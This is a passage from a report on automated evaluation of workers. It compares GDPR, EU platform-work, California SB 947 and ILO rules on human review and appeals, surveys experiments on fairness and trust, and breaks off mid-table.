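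Representatives can raise both the share of wronged workers who appeal and the share of those appeals that succeed. If the share who appeal rose from 20 to 40 percent and the success rate rose from 60 to 75 percent, the correction rate would rise from 12 to 30 percent. The Drivers Union told Seattle in 2021 that rights have little effect without support, especially for drivers who speak limited English or have little experience with bureaucracy. The union provides such support, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The 80 percent reinstatement rate is consistent with the union's claim but doesn't prove it, because drivers with strong cases may have been more likely to seek help.

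Appealing as a group also lets workers compare cases and notice that all the flags came from one scanner, which no single worker could see. Acting together makes any one person harder to single out, too. Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study mostly wanted to settle their own cases individually, but thought challenging the system itself would be more feasible if people acted together. In Seattle, the Working Washington Rights Center's *Gig Drivers Deactivation Group Appeals Meeting* (2025) invited delivery workers to prepare their appeals together. Disputes that depend on individual facts, such as what a passenger did, still need separate hearings.

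Protection from retaliation usually starts with a rule against it. Uber's Seattle policy, for example, prohibits deactivating workers for contacting the company or asserting their legal rights. But a ban on deactivation doesn't cover less visible punishments, such as fewer orders or worse shifts. An employer can make those harder to impose by keeping appeals out of the records that managers and scheduling software use.

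The employer could also test whether workers face retaliation for appealing by sending a simple, one-step invitation to appeal to a random half of flagged workers, and the same invitation to the rest a few months later. If the first half appeal more often and then get worse shifts or lower ratings than the second, the appeals are probably the cause. Comparing workers who appealed with those who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

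## What do laws now require?

Several laws now require employers to adopt some of these protections. Most regulate procedure, such as who makes a decision and what the employer must tell the worker, but hardly any require slack in the measure itself.

The oldest of the four laws discussed here is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's general data protection law, which has applied since 2018. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through apps such as Uber, including the self-employed. California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers most employees in the state. Convention No. 193 of the International Labour Organization (ILO) covers platform workers in any country that ratifies it.

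| | GDPR, Article 22 and related articles | EU Platform Work Directive | California SB 947 | ILO Convention No. 193 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Due in national law on 2 December, but most states are late | Applies from 1 July 2027 | Not in force |
| A person in the decision | Yes, with exceptions | A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account | A person must corroborate the decision if the employer relies primarily on software | "Appropriate human involvement" |
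| Reasons | Information about the logic involved | Written reasons by the day a serious decision takes effect | Notice of the software's role, and a description of the worker's data on request | Written explanation on request |
| Right to a review | Yes, for most permitted automated decisions | Yes | No | "As appropriate" |
| Deadline for a reply | Usually one month | Two weeks | None | "Without unreasonable delay" |
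| Remedy | Compensation for damage | Correction or compensation | No individual claim for lost pay | "Appropriate and effective remedies" |
| Protection from retaliation | No specific rule | Yes | Yes | No specific rule |
| Tolerance in the measure | None | No "undue pressure" on employees | None | None |

### How much the software has to decide

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

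The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an employer whose managers sign off every flag can argue that a person was always involved. Courts have narrowed that gap. The Amsterdam court did not accept that Uber's review was more than symbolic, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. An employer that buys scores from a vendor and nearly always acts on them might be in a similar position.

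The Platform Work Directive closes the gap for platforms, because it covers decisions that software merely supports as well as those it takes.

SB 947 bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone (statute text in CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or can't corroborate it. An employer that relies on the output less than "primarily" has no duty to corroborate anything or to notify the worker.

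The statute doesn't define "primarily". If JFK8's software reports 32 minutes off task and a manager talks to the worker for five minutes before issuing a warning, the employer could claim that it relied primarily on the conversation. If the state took up the case, the employer would have to prove that claim or prove that it had followed the rules. But the case may never start, because an employer that doesn't think it relied primarily on software won't send the worker a notice.

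The duty to corroborate is also weak, since the person may use the same data that produced the output. If a faulty station recorded a worker as idle for 32 minutes, checking the score against the station's log will not reveal the error. An earlier, stricter draft from March required "an independent investigation" whenever software assisted a decision, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026). Such an investigation might have caught more errors, since independent records seem to have helped the screeners in Allegheny County.

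The bill's March draft also protected independent contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) shows that the bill still covered deactivations in June, but the final law protects only employees. A driver wrongly classified as a contractor would have to establish that she is an employee before the law protected her.

The Senate committee illustrated the need for the bill with the case of a Mr Diallo, whose manager was laid off before renewing his contract in a new computer system. The system locked him out, and security escorted him from the building. His firm took three weeks to find the cause, and he lost three weeks' pay. The final law might not have helped him, because he may have been a contractor and because software that acts on an expired date may not be an "automated decision system". The statute defines that term as a process derived from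 machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, and it exempts databases and calculators. An employer could also argue that simple rules like JFK8's fall outside the definition.

### Who reviews, and with what evidence

The directive has the most detailed rules on reviewers. Platforms must have enough reviewers with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. This protection might embolden reviewers who tend to side with their employer, as the professionals interviewed after the hiring and lending experiment did.

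The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties on employers outside the platform economy. It classes AI systems that evaluate workers, or inform decisions on promotion and dismissal, as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand, disregard or reverse the output and stay aware of automation bias. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

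None of these laws clearly requires a reviewer to consult evidence that the software didn't use. The GDPR comes closest by letting the worker give her point of view.

### Reasons, reviews and deadlines

Under Article 11 of the directive, a platform must explain any decision that software took or supported and provide a contact person who can discuss it. For suspensions, refused payments and other serious decisions, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker or her representative can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, substantiated reply.

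If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. This deadline can pass before the platform has to reply to a request for review. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she requests a review on 11 March, any correction is due by 15 March, but the reply isn't due until 25 March. The suspension can also continue during the review, so a courier who earns €500 a week and appeals on the first day could lose €1,000 before getting a reply, even if the platform meets the deadline.

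The duty to correct applies to decisions that infringe a worker's rights, which may not include every decision that is factually wrong. A rider who loses a few orders because he was wrongly marked late might have to show which right the mistake infringed. If a decision did infringe a right, the platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing or abandoning the system. That could help workers who never appealed, such as others wrongly flagged by the same scanner.

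Some self-employed people can't use Article 11, because it excludes anyone who counts as a "business user" under a separate EU regulation on online platforms.

SB 947 gives employees less help in challenging a decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact for more information. On request, an employee can get a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data. The March draft would have given her a copy of the data itself for the past 12 months, which would have made a false entry easier to find. The final law doesn't entitle her to have anyone reconsider the decision.

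Article 15 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) is looser still. Workers should have access to a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them and to a review, "as appropriate", of withheld pay, suspensions, deactivations and terminations. States must ensure "appropriate human involvement", but the text doesn't require a person to carry out the review. The abstract of *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) calls this "meaningful human review", which is more than the wording guarantees, but it also acknowledges that the convention reflects significant compromises.

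### Retaliation and penalties

The directive protects workers from any adverse treatment for complaining to the platform. If a worker can show facts suggesting that the platform dismissed her for using her rights, the platform usually has to prove that it had another reason. This rule covers dismissals and equivalent actions, so a courier who merely gets fewer orders after complaining may have to prove the connection herself. Platforms also have to give workers a private channel for contacting each other, which workers could use to compare flags.

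SB 947 bans retaliation "in any manner", which should include worse shifts. But it protects only employees who use their rights under the law, report violations or help with an investigation. An employee who tells her manager that a score is wrong may not be doing any of these.

Data protection authorities can fine platforms that break the directive's rules on algorithmic management up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's civil penalty, by contrast, is $500 per violation. If a review costs $25, as in the earlier example, and that penalty is the only risk, skipping the review saves money unless the chance of having to pay exceeds 5 percent. For a dispute that costs $200 to investigate, the threshold is 40 percent. Punitive damages and legal fees, which the statute also allows, would lower both thresholds.

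California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce SB 947. The National Law Review explains that employees can sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf, but not for their own lost wages or emotional distress. A bill in the US Congress, the No Robot Bosses Act, would let individuals claim their actual losses or up to $20,000 per violation, but it has little support. Colorado (SB 26-189) and Connecticut (Public Act 26-15) also passed laws on automated decisions in 2026, and New York and New Jersey are considering bills like California's.

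### Which rules require slack?

The clearest legal requirement for slack is an older Californian law on warehouse quotas. According to the Senate committee's summary, an employer may not impose a quota that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet (including reasonable time to walk there) or following safety laws. The employer also may not punish anyone for missing such a quota.

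Suppose a warehouse expects 800 units in eight working hours, and a worker who handles 100 an hour spends 20 minutes going to the toilet. She will handle only about 767 units, which the software records as 95.8 an hour. The employer could correct this predictable error by lowering the quota to 767 or excluding the 20 minutes from her hours. Protecting her from random variation would take averaging or a guard band, and none of the laws compared here requires either.

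Article 12 of the directive might require slack indirectly. It bans platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their health. A deadline that couriers can meet only by running red lights would probably violate this ban, but the directive doesn't specify how many minutes platforms must allow, and the article protects only workers with an employment relationship. The Chinese guidelines directly instruct platforms to relax delivery time limits.

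Slack can also help an employer defend a measure in court, as Amazon's ten-minute tolerance did in France. That gives employers a reason to include slack but doesn't require them to.

The AI Act could make slack easier to calculate. Developers of high-risk systems will have to declare each system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and an employer could use that figure to help set a threshold. The figure will be a rough guide at best, because a system may be less accurate in a particular warehouse than in the developer's tests.

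### Late laws and missing ratifications

Most EU countries missed the directive's deadline. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had met it by late November, while eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, named the same three on 1 December and reported that about half of the other 24 were debating legislation. Two days later, Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, counted four. The fourth was Lithuania, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which attributes the count to an observatory of digital platforms. The European Commission's spokesperson gave no number but confirmed that most states had not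 yet notified it of their laws.

Some of the other countries have partly complied. 444, a Hungarian news site, reports that Malta and Cyprus already give platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have met some of the requirements.

Until a country passes a law implementing the directive, a courier there generally can't enforce it against a private platform, though she can still use the GDPR. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late to implement a directive on whistle-blowers. Such a case may take years, and the fine doesn't go to the workers.

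The ILO convention is further from taking effect. The conference adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 38 abstentions, and the United States voted against it, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*. It comes into force 12 months after two countries register their ratifications, and binds only countries that ratify it. No country appears to have ratified it by early December 2026, and even if two did so that month, it wouldn't come into force until December 2027. The Mauritian government favours ratification, but allAfrica's *Économie des plateformes* reports that the labour ministry was still checking the convention against national law.

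### Objections from employers and workers

Employers have resisted these rules. OnLabor reports that a 2022 ILO expert meeting on platform work ended without conclusions amid strong employer opposition and a walkout. Human Rights Watch reports that employers' groups have asked the European Commission to rewrite parts of the directive.

One objection is cost, because the directive lets workers request a review of any decision that software supports, however minor. If all 755 flagged workers in the earlier example requested one on the same day, an employer would need seven reviewers, each working six hours a day, to reply within two weeks. Few workers appeal, though, so the usual workload would be far smaller. With the wider guard band that left about 512 flags, five reviewers could meet the deadline even if every flagged worker appealed.

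Delay is more serious when a platform receives a report of violence, because a person must make the decision to suspend the driver. But the directive doesn't require a full investigation first. Someone on call could suspend the driver within minutes, give the reasons in writing and leave the detailed examination for the review. A small platform may find it hard to have someone available all night, and according to the directive's preamble, governments should avoid unnecessary burdens on small firms.

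Employers can also fairly complain that terms such as "primarily" and "undue pressure" are too vague to act on. An employer in California can avoid the uncertainty about "primarily" by corroborating every disciplinary decision that involved software and sending the notice each time. The uncertainty is worse for workers, who have less money for a lawsuit to settle what a word means.

Advocates for workers worry about weak enforcement and about who is left out. Wolters Kluwer asks why human review should be limited to platform work when conventional employers use similar software. A German warehouse worker has no rights under the directive, even if her employer's system works exactly like a platform's. The AI Act will fill part of this gap from December 2027, but it contains no right to have a decision reviewed.

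Governments could also use the new rules to weaken old ones. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute told EUobserver that the Czech Republic might use the directive as a Trojan horse to reduce protections elsewhere in its labour law. Article 26 prohibits governments from using the directive to justify lowering the general level of protection for platform workers, but a government could give another reason.

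The other worry is that reviews will be symbolic. None of these laws explicitly requires employers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. But the directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, and the representatives could ask for that evaluation to include a test with planted cases. They can also bring in an expert when a platform introduces a system or changes it substantially, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for the expert.

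## Do appeals and human review raise trust in experiments?

Most experimenters have asked whether people find a decision process fair, not whether they trust it. In one well-controlled study, a right to appeal made the process seem fairer. Human review also made it seem fairer when a person made the final decision, but not when a person only checked the software's decision. There is much less evidence on trust, and almost none of it comes from people whose jobs were at stake.

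### The right to appeal a rejected loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 online participants to read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank's algorithm had rejected. The researchers randomly varied whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, whether Kim got an explanation, whether a bank employee oversaw the algorithm, and whether Kim could appeal. The employee reviewed only cases where the algorithm had low confidence. In one kind of appeal, Kim could object and send more information to the same system. In the other, a different person made a new decision from the information Kim had already given.

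Participants then rated the procedure on seven aspects, such as bias and consistency, and the researchers averaged the answers into a procedural fairness score. The right to appeal had a strong effect, accounting for 14 percent of the variation left after removing the effects of the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.14). If both kinds of appeal worked equally well, that is a gap of about 0.85 standard deviations between people who read that Kim could appeal and those who read that Kim couldn't. The two kinds did not differ significantly, and the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on the size of the stakes, the explanation or the employee.

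Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it made one. With roughly 133 people in each half of the sample, the true effect could be as large as a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. It is unlikely to be close to the effect of the appeal.

Part of the appeal's effect is almost automatic. One of the seven ratings was about whether the decision could be corrected, and the right to appeal affected this far more than anything else (a partial eta squared of 0.46). People who have just read that Kim can appeal will naturally agree that there is a way to appeal. Two other ratings are more revealing. On a scale from −3 to 3, the averages were:

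| What Kim could do after the rejection | Kim could express a view | Kim could influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and send more information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a different person for a new decision | −0.65 | −1.30 |

An appeal improved both ratings, but all of them stayed below zero. On average, participants still didn't think that Kim had a say.

Explanations mainly improved a separate rating of how well the bank had informed Kim. The researchers didn't measure trust, and nobody learned whether an appeal succeeded.

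An earlier experiment on social media was less encouraging. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several ways for users to appeal when an algorithm moderates their content. Yurrita and colleagues note that none of the designs made the decisions seem fairer, and ratings of trustworthiness didn't improve either. Vaccaro's participants wrote appeals, whereas those in the loan experiment only read that Kim could make one. People may think better of an appeal process when they read about it than when they have to write the appeal, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

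### Checking the software or making the decision

Human involvement mattered much more in a later experiment by the same group. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, had 223 people read about a city that uses AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In some versions, the AI's assessment of a property led directly to a warning letter. In the others, the AI flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated the result and decided whether to send the letter.

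Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, which together make up perceived trustworthiness in a widely used model from organisational psychology. Perceived trustworthiness gives people a reason to trust, but whether they do also depends on how trusting they are and how much is at risk.

Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity higher when the civil servant decided. This explained 32 percent of the variation in ability ratings, 18 percent in benevolence and 24 percent in integrity, although the researchers hadn't planned the integrity test in advance. On the same scale from −3 to 3, benevolence rose from −1.68 to −0.49, so participants still doubted that the decision-maker meant well. Perceived fairness rose by about 1.25 points. Neither the type of model nor the source of its data had a significant effect on integrity ratings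 by itself.

According to *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the human's role may explain why the two experiments disagree. The bank employee supervised an algorithm that made the decisions, while the civil servant used an algorithm for advice. An experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) fits this explanation, because a person supervised every decision in it and the researchers still found no evidence that the process seemed fairer. But the bank and city experiments also differed in their institutions and survey questions, so the human's role may not be the whole explanation.

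Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, varied the degree of human involvement within a single experiment. They recruited 1,598 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and described decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. Participants rated the fairness of one of four procedures:

| Procedure | Perceived fairness |
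|---|---|
| A person decides, with an algorithm's advice, and always does a separate analysis | Highest |
| A person decides without an algorithm | Middle |
| A person decides, but usually relies on the algorithm alone | Middle |
| The algorithm decides and nobody can override it | Lowest |

Participants thought a procedure was fairer when it involved a person than when it used the algorithm alone, even if that person usually relied on the algorithm. Their beliefs about each procedure's accuracy explained part of the differences, but they had no evidence of accuracy because they did not see the outcome of any case.

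Deferral saves reviewers' time by sending only doubtful cases to a person. But it closely resembles the bank employee's role, which did not raise perceived fairness. A manager who formally decided every case but nearly always followed the software might seem fairer, even if they caught few errors. Workers might change their minds once they noticed how rarely the manager disagreed, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

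### Experiments about work

Real employees' views seem to depend on the task. Nagtegaal (2021), as summarised by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, asked public employees about different kinds of management decision. They thought human decisions were fairer than automated ones for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and automated decisions were fairer for simple tasks. Decisions that combined a human and an algorithm fell between the two, but did not differ significantly from those made by a human alone. If warehouse workers think the same way, human review might improve perceived fairness more when the system judges teamwork than when it counts scanned parcels.

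*Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this section's question. The experiment compared management by a human, by an algorithm, and by an algorithm with human oversight, and studied both decision quality and workers' trust. The preliminary finding is that adding oversight to algorithmic management can improve both, which would let an employer gain trust without giving up accuracy. The result is promising, but other researchers can't yet evaluate it because the published abstract gives no effect size and no full version seems to have followed.

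Pomrehn and Wehner (2025), in *Employee Affective Reactions to Algorithmic Management*, studied how employees react to automated management without human review. In their experiment, 354 people with jobs in Germany each read a scenario in which a human or an algorithm assigned work, allocated training or evaluated performance. The researchers also varied how much detail participants received about the decision. Participants rated on five-point scales how creepy the situation felt, whether they would have a chance to show their abilities, and how concerned they were about privacy.

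For performance evaluation with little detail, an algorithm reduced the perceived chance to show one's abilities by 0.79 points compared with a human. The reduction was 0.45 points larger for assigning work, at 1.24 points. An algorithm also made assigning work feel 0.45 points creepier, and this effect didn't differ significantly for evaluation. Using an algorithm had no significant effect on privacy concerns.

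But participants found performance evaluation 1.43 points creepier than work assignment even when a human did both. The type of decision made about three times as much difference as replacing the human with an algorithm. If other employees feel the same way, putting a person back in charge would remove only a small part of their discomfort. Pomrehn and Wehner did not measure trust, so their results can't show how much trust employees lose or whether an appeal would restore it.

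Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people mind having an AI manager. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an experiment on Mechanical Turk that found no significant difference between AI and human management in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or future commitment. It also cites five studies in which participants reported lower status and more negative emotions under algorithmic management, including some where a manager based on GPT-3 gave live instructions and feedback. Both results could be right, because someone can consider a manager fair and still feel belittled.

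### Letting people adjust the result

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had participants forecast outcomes such as students' test scores and choose between a statistical model's forecasts and their own. Many more chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts slightly. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference.

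This finding is about the people who use an algorithm, not the people it evaluates. A manager who can move each worker's score by two points might be more willing to rely on the software. The workers would benefit only if the manager's adjustments corrected errors, and they might not know that the manager can make them.

Reliance can also rise for reasons other than trust. Irlenbusch's survey of economic experiments, *Human Trust in AI* (2026), cites research by Greiner and colleagues in which performance pay and tournaments made people rely more on an algorithm's advice than fixed pay did.

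Later experiments suggest that people are reluctant to use algorithms partly because they don't want to give up control. Irlenbusch cites work by Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants used both human and AI agents too little, even when the agents clearly performed better. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that performance feedback made people rely more on AI but rarely eliminated their wish to keep control. Being able to override the algorithm might satisfy that wish in a manager, but a worker with a right to appeal has much less control because someone else still makes the decision.

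### Outcome against procedure

People trust a system more when it gives them what they want. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tested this with 929 adults in Germany. Each participant went through four simulated situations, two about work (task assignment and working-time arrangements) and two about garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences, waited while an AI system supposedly compared them with other people's, then learned whether they had got what they wanted.

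In reality, the study had no AI system and no other applicants. The researchers gave each participant their preferred option in two randomly chosen situations and an alternative in the other two. They also varied how much participants learned about the decision. Some got no explanation, some got a short list of the factors that counted, and some got a long technical description with a diagram of a neural network.

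A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system. It even raised ratings of procedural fairness, although the procedure was the same whether participants won or lost. The Bayes factors for these effects, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, were above 10 to the power of 150. The effects therefore almost certainly exist, but they need not be large, because with 929 people giving four ratings each, even a moderate effect would produce very strong evidence.

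The data strongly favoured the conclusion that the amount of explanation had no effect on trust or fairness. Explanations also didn't reduce the negative effect of a bad outcome. Irlenbusch mentions a similar result from hiring, where explaining how an algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics didn't make people more willing to accept it.

This does not show that outcomes matter more than appeals. Explanations were the only part of the procedure that Esch and colleagues varied, and nobody could appeal. In the loan experiment, the researchers varied the right to appeal, but the bank always rejected Kim. To compare the two directly, an experimenter would have to vary both the outcome and the right to appeal among the same participants.

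If outcomes do drive trust, preventing false flags may build more of it than correcting them. In the earlier example of 755 flags, a wider guard band prevented about 243 false flags, while the appeal panel reversed 61 flags. The guard band spared about four times as many people a bad outcome, and those people would never receive an undeserved warning that they might resent.

However, favourable outcomes aren't always correct. An employer could probably raise trust by never flagging anyone, but would then miss every worker who fell below the standard. Irlenbusch argues that people's reliance on a system should match its actual abilities and limits. By that standard, an employer whose software is often wrong should fix the errors before trying to raise trust in it.

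### Does an appeal raise trust in those who lose it?

Some people who appeal get a better outcome, and the rest get a second bad one. In the earlier example, the panel reversed 61 warnings and upheld 63. If a win raised a worker's trust by as much as a loss lowered it, these 124 workers would on average trust the employer slightly less than before. With the panel that rejected almost every appeal, six workers won and 118 lost. For average trust to stay the same, each win would have to raise trust nearly 20 times as much as each loss lowered it.

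The right to appeal might also reassure workers who never use it. The experiment on Kim's loan supports this for perceived fairness, but it ended before anyone could lose an appeal.

A good process may make a negative outcome easier to accept. Yurrita and colleagues cite research on human decision-makers that found people with a strong influence over the process were more likely to consider a negative outcome fair. But participants in their own experiment didn't believe an appeal gave Kim much influence. A panel that lets a worker present evidence and responds to each point might do better than an online form, though none of the experiments described here tested that.

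Winning an appeal may affect workers' feelings about the reviewer more than their trust in the system. Irlenbusch, Bauer and Gill (2024) found that when the people affected knew an algorithm's score, they saw a person's decision to override it as an act of kindness. A wrongly flagged worker might be grateful to a manager who cancelled a warning and still expect the software to make the same mistake next month. If workers see corrections as favours, they might also take a refusal personally, even when the original flag was right.

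An experimenter could test whether a right to appeal raises trust with a paid task in which the software makes occasional errors and only some participants can appeal. The experimenter would measure trust before and after the software flags a participant, and again after any appeal. To find the effect of winning an appeal, the experimenter could assign cases at random to a strict or a lenient panel, so that among people with equally strong cases, some would win and others would lose. Simply comparing winners with losers wouldn't be enough, since people with stronger cases win more often and may have different attitudes to begin with. The experimenter could correct the strict panel's mistakes before paying anyone.

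### No test of slack

No experiment appears to have tested how trust or perceived fairness changes when an automated evaluation includes slack, such as a grace margin, a longer averaging period or an allowance of forgiven errors. Researchers have instead tested explanations, appeals and human involvement.

The closest study is an online experiment by Strobel on automated bonus decisions, which also considers how fair the process is and how much people trust it. It compares a performance threshold that the decision-maker sets before knowing how workers performed with one set afterwards. The timing could affect trust, because an employer who sets the threshold afterwards can choose it to avoid paying. But the experiment doesn't address how much tolerance the threshold contains.

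Slack could affect trust in two ways that an experimenter would need to separate. It reduces false flags, which should raise trust even if workers don't know about the slack. If workers do know, they might see the employer as more reasonable for allowing for errors, or they might see the software as unreliable because the employer has admitted that it makes them.

Four groups would be enough to tell these apart. Two would work under a strict threshold and two under a lenient one, and the experimenter would tell one group in each pair how strict its threshold was. After the task, every participant could play a trust game, in which a worker decides how much money to send to the employer, the experimenter triples it, and the employer chooses how much to send back. Sending money makes the worker vulnerable to the employer, so the amount sent is closer to the definition of trust than a fairness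 rating is. Each group would need about 250 people to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between any two groups.

### From online participants to employees

Each of the main experiments lacks something that an employer would want to know:

| Experiment | Participants | Varied an appeal or human involvement? | Measured trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
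| Yurrita and colleagues, loan | Online, judging Kim's case | Both | No, fairness |
| Yurrita and colleagues, rentals | Online, judging a city's process | Human involvement | No, trustworthiness and fairness |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Online, judging public decisions | Human involvement | No, fairness |
| Schauer and colleagues | In an economic experiment | Human involvement | Yes, preliminary result |
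| Pomrehn and Wehner | Employees, judging a scenario | Human or algorithm, but no review | No, creepiness and related reactions |
| Esch and colleagues | Online, in a simulation | Neither | Yes, in the software |

Researchers often used fictional cases deliberately. Yurrita and colleagues told participants about Kim so that anger or relief at their own result wouldn't distort their view of the process. This makes the effect of an appeal easier to isolate, but it also removes the influence of a person's own result, which was the strongest in the experiment by Esch and colleagues. A worker who has just received a warning can't set that influence aside.

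Like the job seekers who valued re-review, participants in the loan experiment didn't know how often appeals succeeded. Employees learn this from colleagues. If the first ten people in a warehouse to appeal all lose, the eleventh will judge the panel by its record, and may trust the employer less than if there had been no panel. Half of the participants judging Kim's case finished within eight minutes, which left no time to learn from other people's appeals.

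These scenarios also didn't involve the fear of retaliation that can keep employees from appealing. The rentals experiment is a little closer to employment than the loan experiment, since residents can't switch city governments as easily as loan applicants can switch banks. The paper suggests that this lack of alternatives may be why benevolence ratings were negative throughout.

The samples differ from many workforces as well. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, 63 percent of participants were men, more than half were under 35, and over three-quarters reported a four-year college degree or a professional degree as their highest qualification. People with that much education may find it easier to imagine writing a successful appeal than a warehouse worker who speaks little English would. Random assignment makes comparisons within such a sample fair, but it doesn't make the sample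 representative of warehouse workers.

Esch and colleagues also asked about trust in the AI system, so their results may not apply to trust in an employer.

Experiments could close some of these gaps for fairly little money. Mechanical Turk workers already face evaluation that affects their income, because clients can reject their work. An experimenter could hire them for several weeks, have software evaluate their work, and randomly give half of them a right to appeal its mistakes. Their later choice between working for the same client and taking an equally paid job elsewhere would be better evidence of trust than a rating of Kim's bank, provided the experimenter eventually paid everyone whom the software had wrongly rejected.

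## Do these measures raise trust among employees in real workplaces?

In field experiments, giving employees more say improved their attitudes to their appraisals, and at one company a new appraisal system raised trust in management. But people did the appraising in all of these studies. There appear to be no comparable tests of slack, human review or appeals in automated systems, so the evidence on automated evaluation comes from case studies and surveys, which are weaker.

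### Appraisals with due process

Taylor and colleagues (1995), in *Due-Process in Performance-Appraisal*, randomly assigned pairs of employees and managers to either the existing appraisal system or one based on the legal idea of due process. According to Pichler, Beenen and Wood, in *Feedback Frequency and Appraisal Reactions*, due process in an appraisal has three elements: notice, meaning that employees know the standards beforehand and receive regular feedback; a hearing, in which they can give their side; and judgement based on relevant evidence. An appeal procedure can help to provide the hearing and the evidence.

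Employees in the due-process group received lower ratings than the others, but they considered the system fairer and their appraisals more accurate. They also thought better of their managers and were more intent on staying. So people can consider a procedure fair even when it doesn't give them what they want. Brockner reports in *High procedural fairness* that more than 40 studies have found that a fair procedure increases people's support for a system most when the outcome is bad.

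The lower ratings may be a sign that the new system worked. Managers who used it reported distorting appraisals less to serve their own interests. If they had previously inflated ratings to avoid arguments, honest ratings would be lower. But employees can believe an appraisal is accurate when it isn't, and the new ratings could also have been too harsh.

None of the reactions in this experiment amounts to trust, and someone may intend to stay only because the pay is good. The new system also combined all three elements, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. Pichler and colleagues note that other researchers have pooled studies of the hearing, but that there are too few studies of evidence-based judgement to pool. That is unfortunate, because evidence is probably the element that does most to correct errors.

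Two other studies of appraisals by people support the same conclusion. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Procedural justice and performance appraisal* (1993), reports a field experiment in which employees became more satisfied with an appraisal system after it gained several features meant to make it fair. Its proposed explanation for the increase didn't fit the data. In *Managers' reactions to procedurally just performance management systems*, Taylor, Masterson and colleagues (1998) found in two samples that managers who thought their latest evaluation was unfair reacted better than other managers to the introduction of a fairer system. Wrongly flagged workers might likewise gain the most trust from a good appeal process. But dissatisfied people's opinions also have more room to improve, whatever the employer changes.

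### Trust in management at a plastics manufacturer

In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) surveyed production employees and supervisors at a small, non-union plastics manufacturer in the American Midwest three times over 14 months. Each survey had 166 to 193 respondents. Mayer and Davis measured trust in top management by asking, for example, whether employees would let top management have complete control over their future in the company.

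Employees had complained that their appraisals didn't reflect their work and that good work didn't lead to better pay. Between the second and third surveys, top management bought a standard appraisal system without involving employees in the choice. Under the new system, each employee filled out a self-rating on a form like the supervisor's, and the two had to meet and reconcile their ratings before the supervisor submitted any. This resembles the suggestion that an employer send each worker the specific claim against her and ask whether it is right.

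The company appraised people on the anniversary of their hiring, so by the third survey some had been through the new process and others hadn't. The month in which someone was hired is close to random, which allowed Mayer and Davis to compare the two groups. These are the averages on a five-point scale:

| | No new appraisal yet: before | After | New appraisal: before | After |
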